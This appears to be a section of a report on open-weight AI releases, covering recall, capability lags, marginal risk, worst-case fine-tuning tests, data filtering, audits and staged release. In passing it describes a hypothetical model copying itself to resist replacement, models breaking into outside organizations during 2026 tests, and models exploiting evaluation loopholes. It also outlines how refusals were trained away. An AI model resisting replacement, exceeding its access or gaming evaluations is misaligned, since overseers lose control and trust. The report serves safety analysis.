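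With open weights, ending the danger sooner helps far more than a quick recall. When *r* is 0.9, cutting *D* from 30 days to 2 reduces the harm by only 2.8 units. Halving *H* to 60 days reduces it from 108.2 to 54.2, and this could be done, for instance, by repairing vulnerable software faster.

The formula unrealistically counts every day as equally harmful. *r* must also measure harmful use, which may be very different from the number of copies. If a thousand hobbyists delete a model but the one criminal group using it does not, *r* is still close to 1. When the danger is a single catastrophe, *h* can stand for its daily chance of happening. If that chance is one in 10,000, the hosted model stopped after two days has about a 0.02% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the open model has about a 1.1% chance.

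### Whether other models can do the same harm

Some dangers come from a capability, such as skill at breaking into networks, that other developers' models will eventually have too. Withdrawing a model then delays attackers only until they can get that capability elsewhere. If they turn to another hosted model, its developer can withdraw that one too, but nobody can withdraw an open model once it has the capability.

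Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day up to May 28, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

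Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

An average lag across many skills may also be wrong for the skill that matters. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed like February's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks but was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated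 attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

These lags start roughly when the closed model is released, and some of the time passes before anyone finds the danger. If an open substitute arrives six months after the release and the developer discovers the problem after four, a recall gives defenders two months. That could be enough to fix an important program, but the recall is of little use if they do nothing with the time.

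In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, applied this argument to the suspension of Fable 5. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of the UK institute's simulated attacks in two of ten tries, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in three, and that Chinese developers had published strong coding models around the time of the suspension. He conceded that this did not prove those models equal to Mythos. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The suspension may therefore have kept some capability from attackers for a while, and Krikorian accepted that this delay had some value.

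Substitutes matter much less when only one model has the fault. Suppose a model copies itself to other machines whenever someone tries to replace it, and equally capable rivals don't. Recalling it removes that danger however many rivals there are, and having rivals makes the recall easier because customers can switch to them. If the weights are public, most people would probably delete a model that disobeys them, but a single remaining copy could start spreading again.

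It may be hard to tell whether a fault is limited to one model. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during security tests in 2026, so similar training may be producing similar tendencies at different developers. Recalling one of those models would leave the others running.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Supporters of open models argue that a release is dangerous only if it makes matters worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this added danger marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In their method, an analyst starts with a specific threat and assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defenses work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties.

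Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in fake sexual images, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. The judgment about software is now almost three years old. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This result is a reason to repeat the 2024 analysis, although writing an attack from a fix is a different task from finding a new flaw.

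The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus, as of January 2025, on judging openness by marginal risk. If an equally capable open model is already public, a developer gains very little by keeping its own model closed so that it can be recalled, at least against dangers that come from the model's capabilities. After a recall, attackers would switch to the public model.

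*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the last one a "slippery slope". If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than its predecessor, the danger more than doubles after eight releases, even though each increase is small. Closed models are also a misleading baseline, because their developers can withdraw them and leave the open model as the only source of the capability.

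A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It proposes deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation, which would at least warn defenders.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and doesn't consider scenarios in which AI takes over. Those omissions weaken it as an argument for giving up recall. A developer can test for a known danger before release, but it may need a recall to deal with one it didn't foresee. Even for known dangers, Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

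Open weights also help outside researchers, who can look inside the model, keep using the same version for years and find faults that the developer missed. Faster discovery shortens *D* in the formula, but this does little good once a model is public unless the discovery also helps defenders shorten *H*. The developer could instead let selected researchers study the weights privately, which would keep a recall possible, though it might not select its sharpest critics.

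Defenders make a similar case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, said this was overstated because hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as ransomware groups can.

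Nobody can withdraw an open model, and that certainty matters most during an attack. Over a longer period, a hosted model may work just as well. The Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic did not publish, to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release.

Open models can also make society more resilient to shared failures. If thousands of products depend on one hosted model, they can all fail together when it has a fault or goes offline. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people customize open models more, so their failures should be less alike. But many customized versions may be built on the same few open models, and if one of those original models has a deep flaw, its developer can't correct the versions built on it.

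The argument about power is harder to answer, because anyone who can stop an attacker from using a model can also stop everyone else. Krikorian described the June order as a new instrument of state power. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. Even with safeguards like those in the FRONTIER Act, users would have to rely on the government to follow the law, which someone with a copy of the weights does not have to do.

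That protection doesn't require developers to publish their most capable models. As long as good open models trail the frontier by several months, a user cut off from the newest hosted model can switch to an open one that is months behind. That gap could still hurt a defender whose attackers have a newer model. The open models will also become outdated if developers stop publishing new ones, so the protection depends on some developers continuing to publish models they can't recall.

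*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, defends openness as the default but accepts that the strongest argument against it is that a release can't be undone. Its author would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would.

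A high standard of evidence makes sense for a government ban, which takes the decision away from the developer, but it is a poor guide to what the developer should do. In the example at the start of this section, waiting was the right choice at a 2% chance of danger, which is far from clear evidence.

### Testing for the worst that others could do

Before publishing weights, a developer can try to make the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could. Checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, because others can remove the refusals.

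Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained two specialized versions:

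- For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert data. This included laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
- For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles from competitions and kept harder puzzles back for the final test.

OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with a browser. The hacking version gained little from its training, and without hints it completed none of five simulated network attacks. OpenAI's internal safety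 advisory group concluded that neither version reached the High level, and the company released the model.

The tests have several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The training sets were fairly small, the model had only simple tools, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models the same way, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. The researchers also warned that a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out. The tests used the training methods of 2025, but an attacker can use any method invented since.

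Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged its own model by its own framework, with no outside oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, whereas OpenAI published its tests.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model is harder for attackers to misuse if it never learned the information they want. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology.

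The filter searched each document for suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. A small classifier screened the rest for removal. The process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more suspicious terms.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats, using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and 10,000 training steps. The models still scored low on a test of such knowledge. In earlier work, several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo other protections. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

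But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a web search. An attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defense the team tried. The models were also small and weaker than the best models of their size, so the same filter might not work on a frontier model.

OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that the details of filtering matter. They think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for simple behaviors such as toxicity. It may be especially difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. There is also no obvious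 set of documents whose removal would stop a model from going rogue.

### Letting outsiders examine the weights

In a full-access audit, the developer lets outside testers work with the weights before publication, so they can retrain the model as an attacker would instead of only sending it prompts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names these audits and the filtering of training data as two of the most important measures for open models. This judgment is the best guess of the institute's researchers, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

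An outside audit would partly answer the complaint that OpenAI judged its own model, as long as the auditors could publish an unwelcome result. It would still cover only the dangers the auditors thought to look for. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It recommends the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for any open model that would be more capable than the best closed models. That is sensible, because no other model would yet offer the same capability and the developer would give up the most by publishing.

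### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can also release a model in stages and learn from each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest version in February and one with 355 million weights in May. It released the 774 million and 1.5 billion weight versions later, after finding minimal evidence of misuse and consulting outside partners.

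OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it couldn't have reversed the stages already completed. If it had discovered a serious danger in the May version, it could have held back the two larger models, but the two smaller ones would have stayed public. This kind of staging also depends on using the small models to predict what the large ones will do, and some abilities may appear only in the largest version. The nine months did allow time for study. Solaiman writes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

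In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the weights. This let them look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. The UK AI Security Institute considered the model's gain in cyberattack skill one of the largest it had seen. According to Krikorian, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May, and developers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Most of the flaws did not amount to working attacks, but the model was finding them much faster than people could fix them. If an open model reaches the same level within four to seven months, many of the flaws may still be unpatched.

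Anthropic could have ended anyone's access during this stage. One disadvantage is that the developer decides who gets protected first. Mozilla was included, but a small company that writes a hospital's appointment software might not be. A small group of users may also find fewer faults than the general public would.

Limiting access at the start still helps safety, because that is when the developer has had the least time to learn about the model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi calls day one "the most dangerous day." Thezvi also criticizes the AI Kill Switch Act for using past revenue to decide which companies it covers, which could leave a new product uncovered.

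A developer that eventually wants to publish a model's weights could first give access to a small group, then sell access through an API, and release the weights last. Casper and colleagues favor this staged approach because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. Özcan and colleagues would make the conditions for publication stricter as models become more capable. The developer would still need fine-tuning tests and an audit before the last stage, because it can't learn everything attackers could get from the weights by watching hosted use.

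The developer also has to decide how long to wait before publishing the weights. Once another company has published an equally capable model, keeping the weights private gives little protection against dangers that come from the model's capabilities, which may be a reason to publish then. But if every careful developer waits for someone else to go first, the least careful one may make the irreversible decision for all of them.
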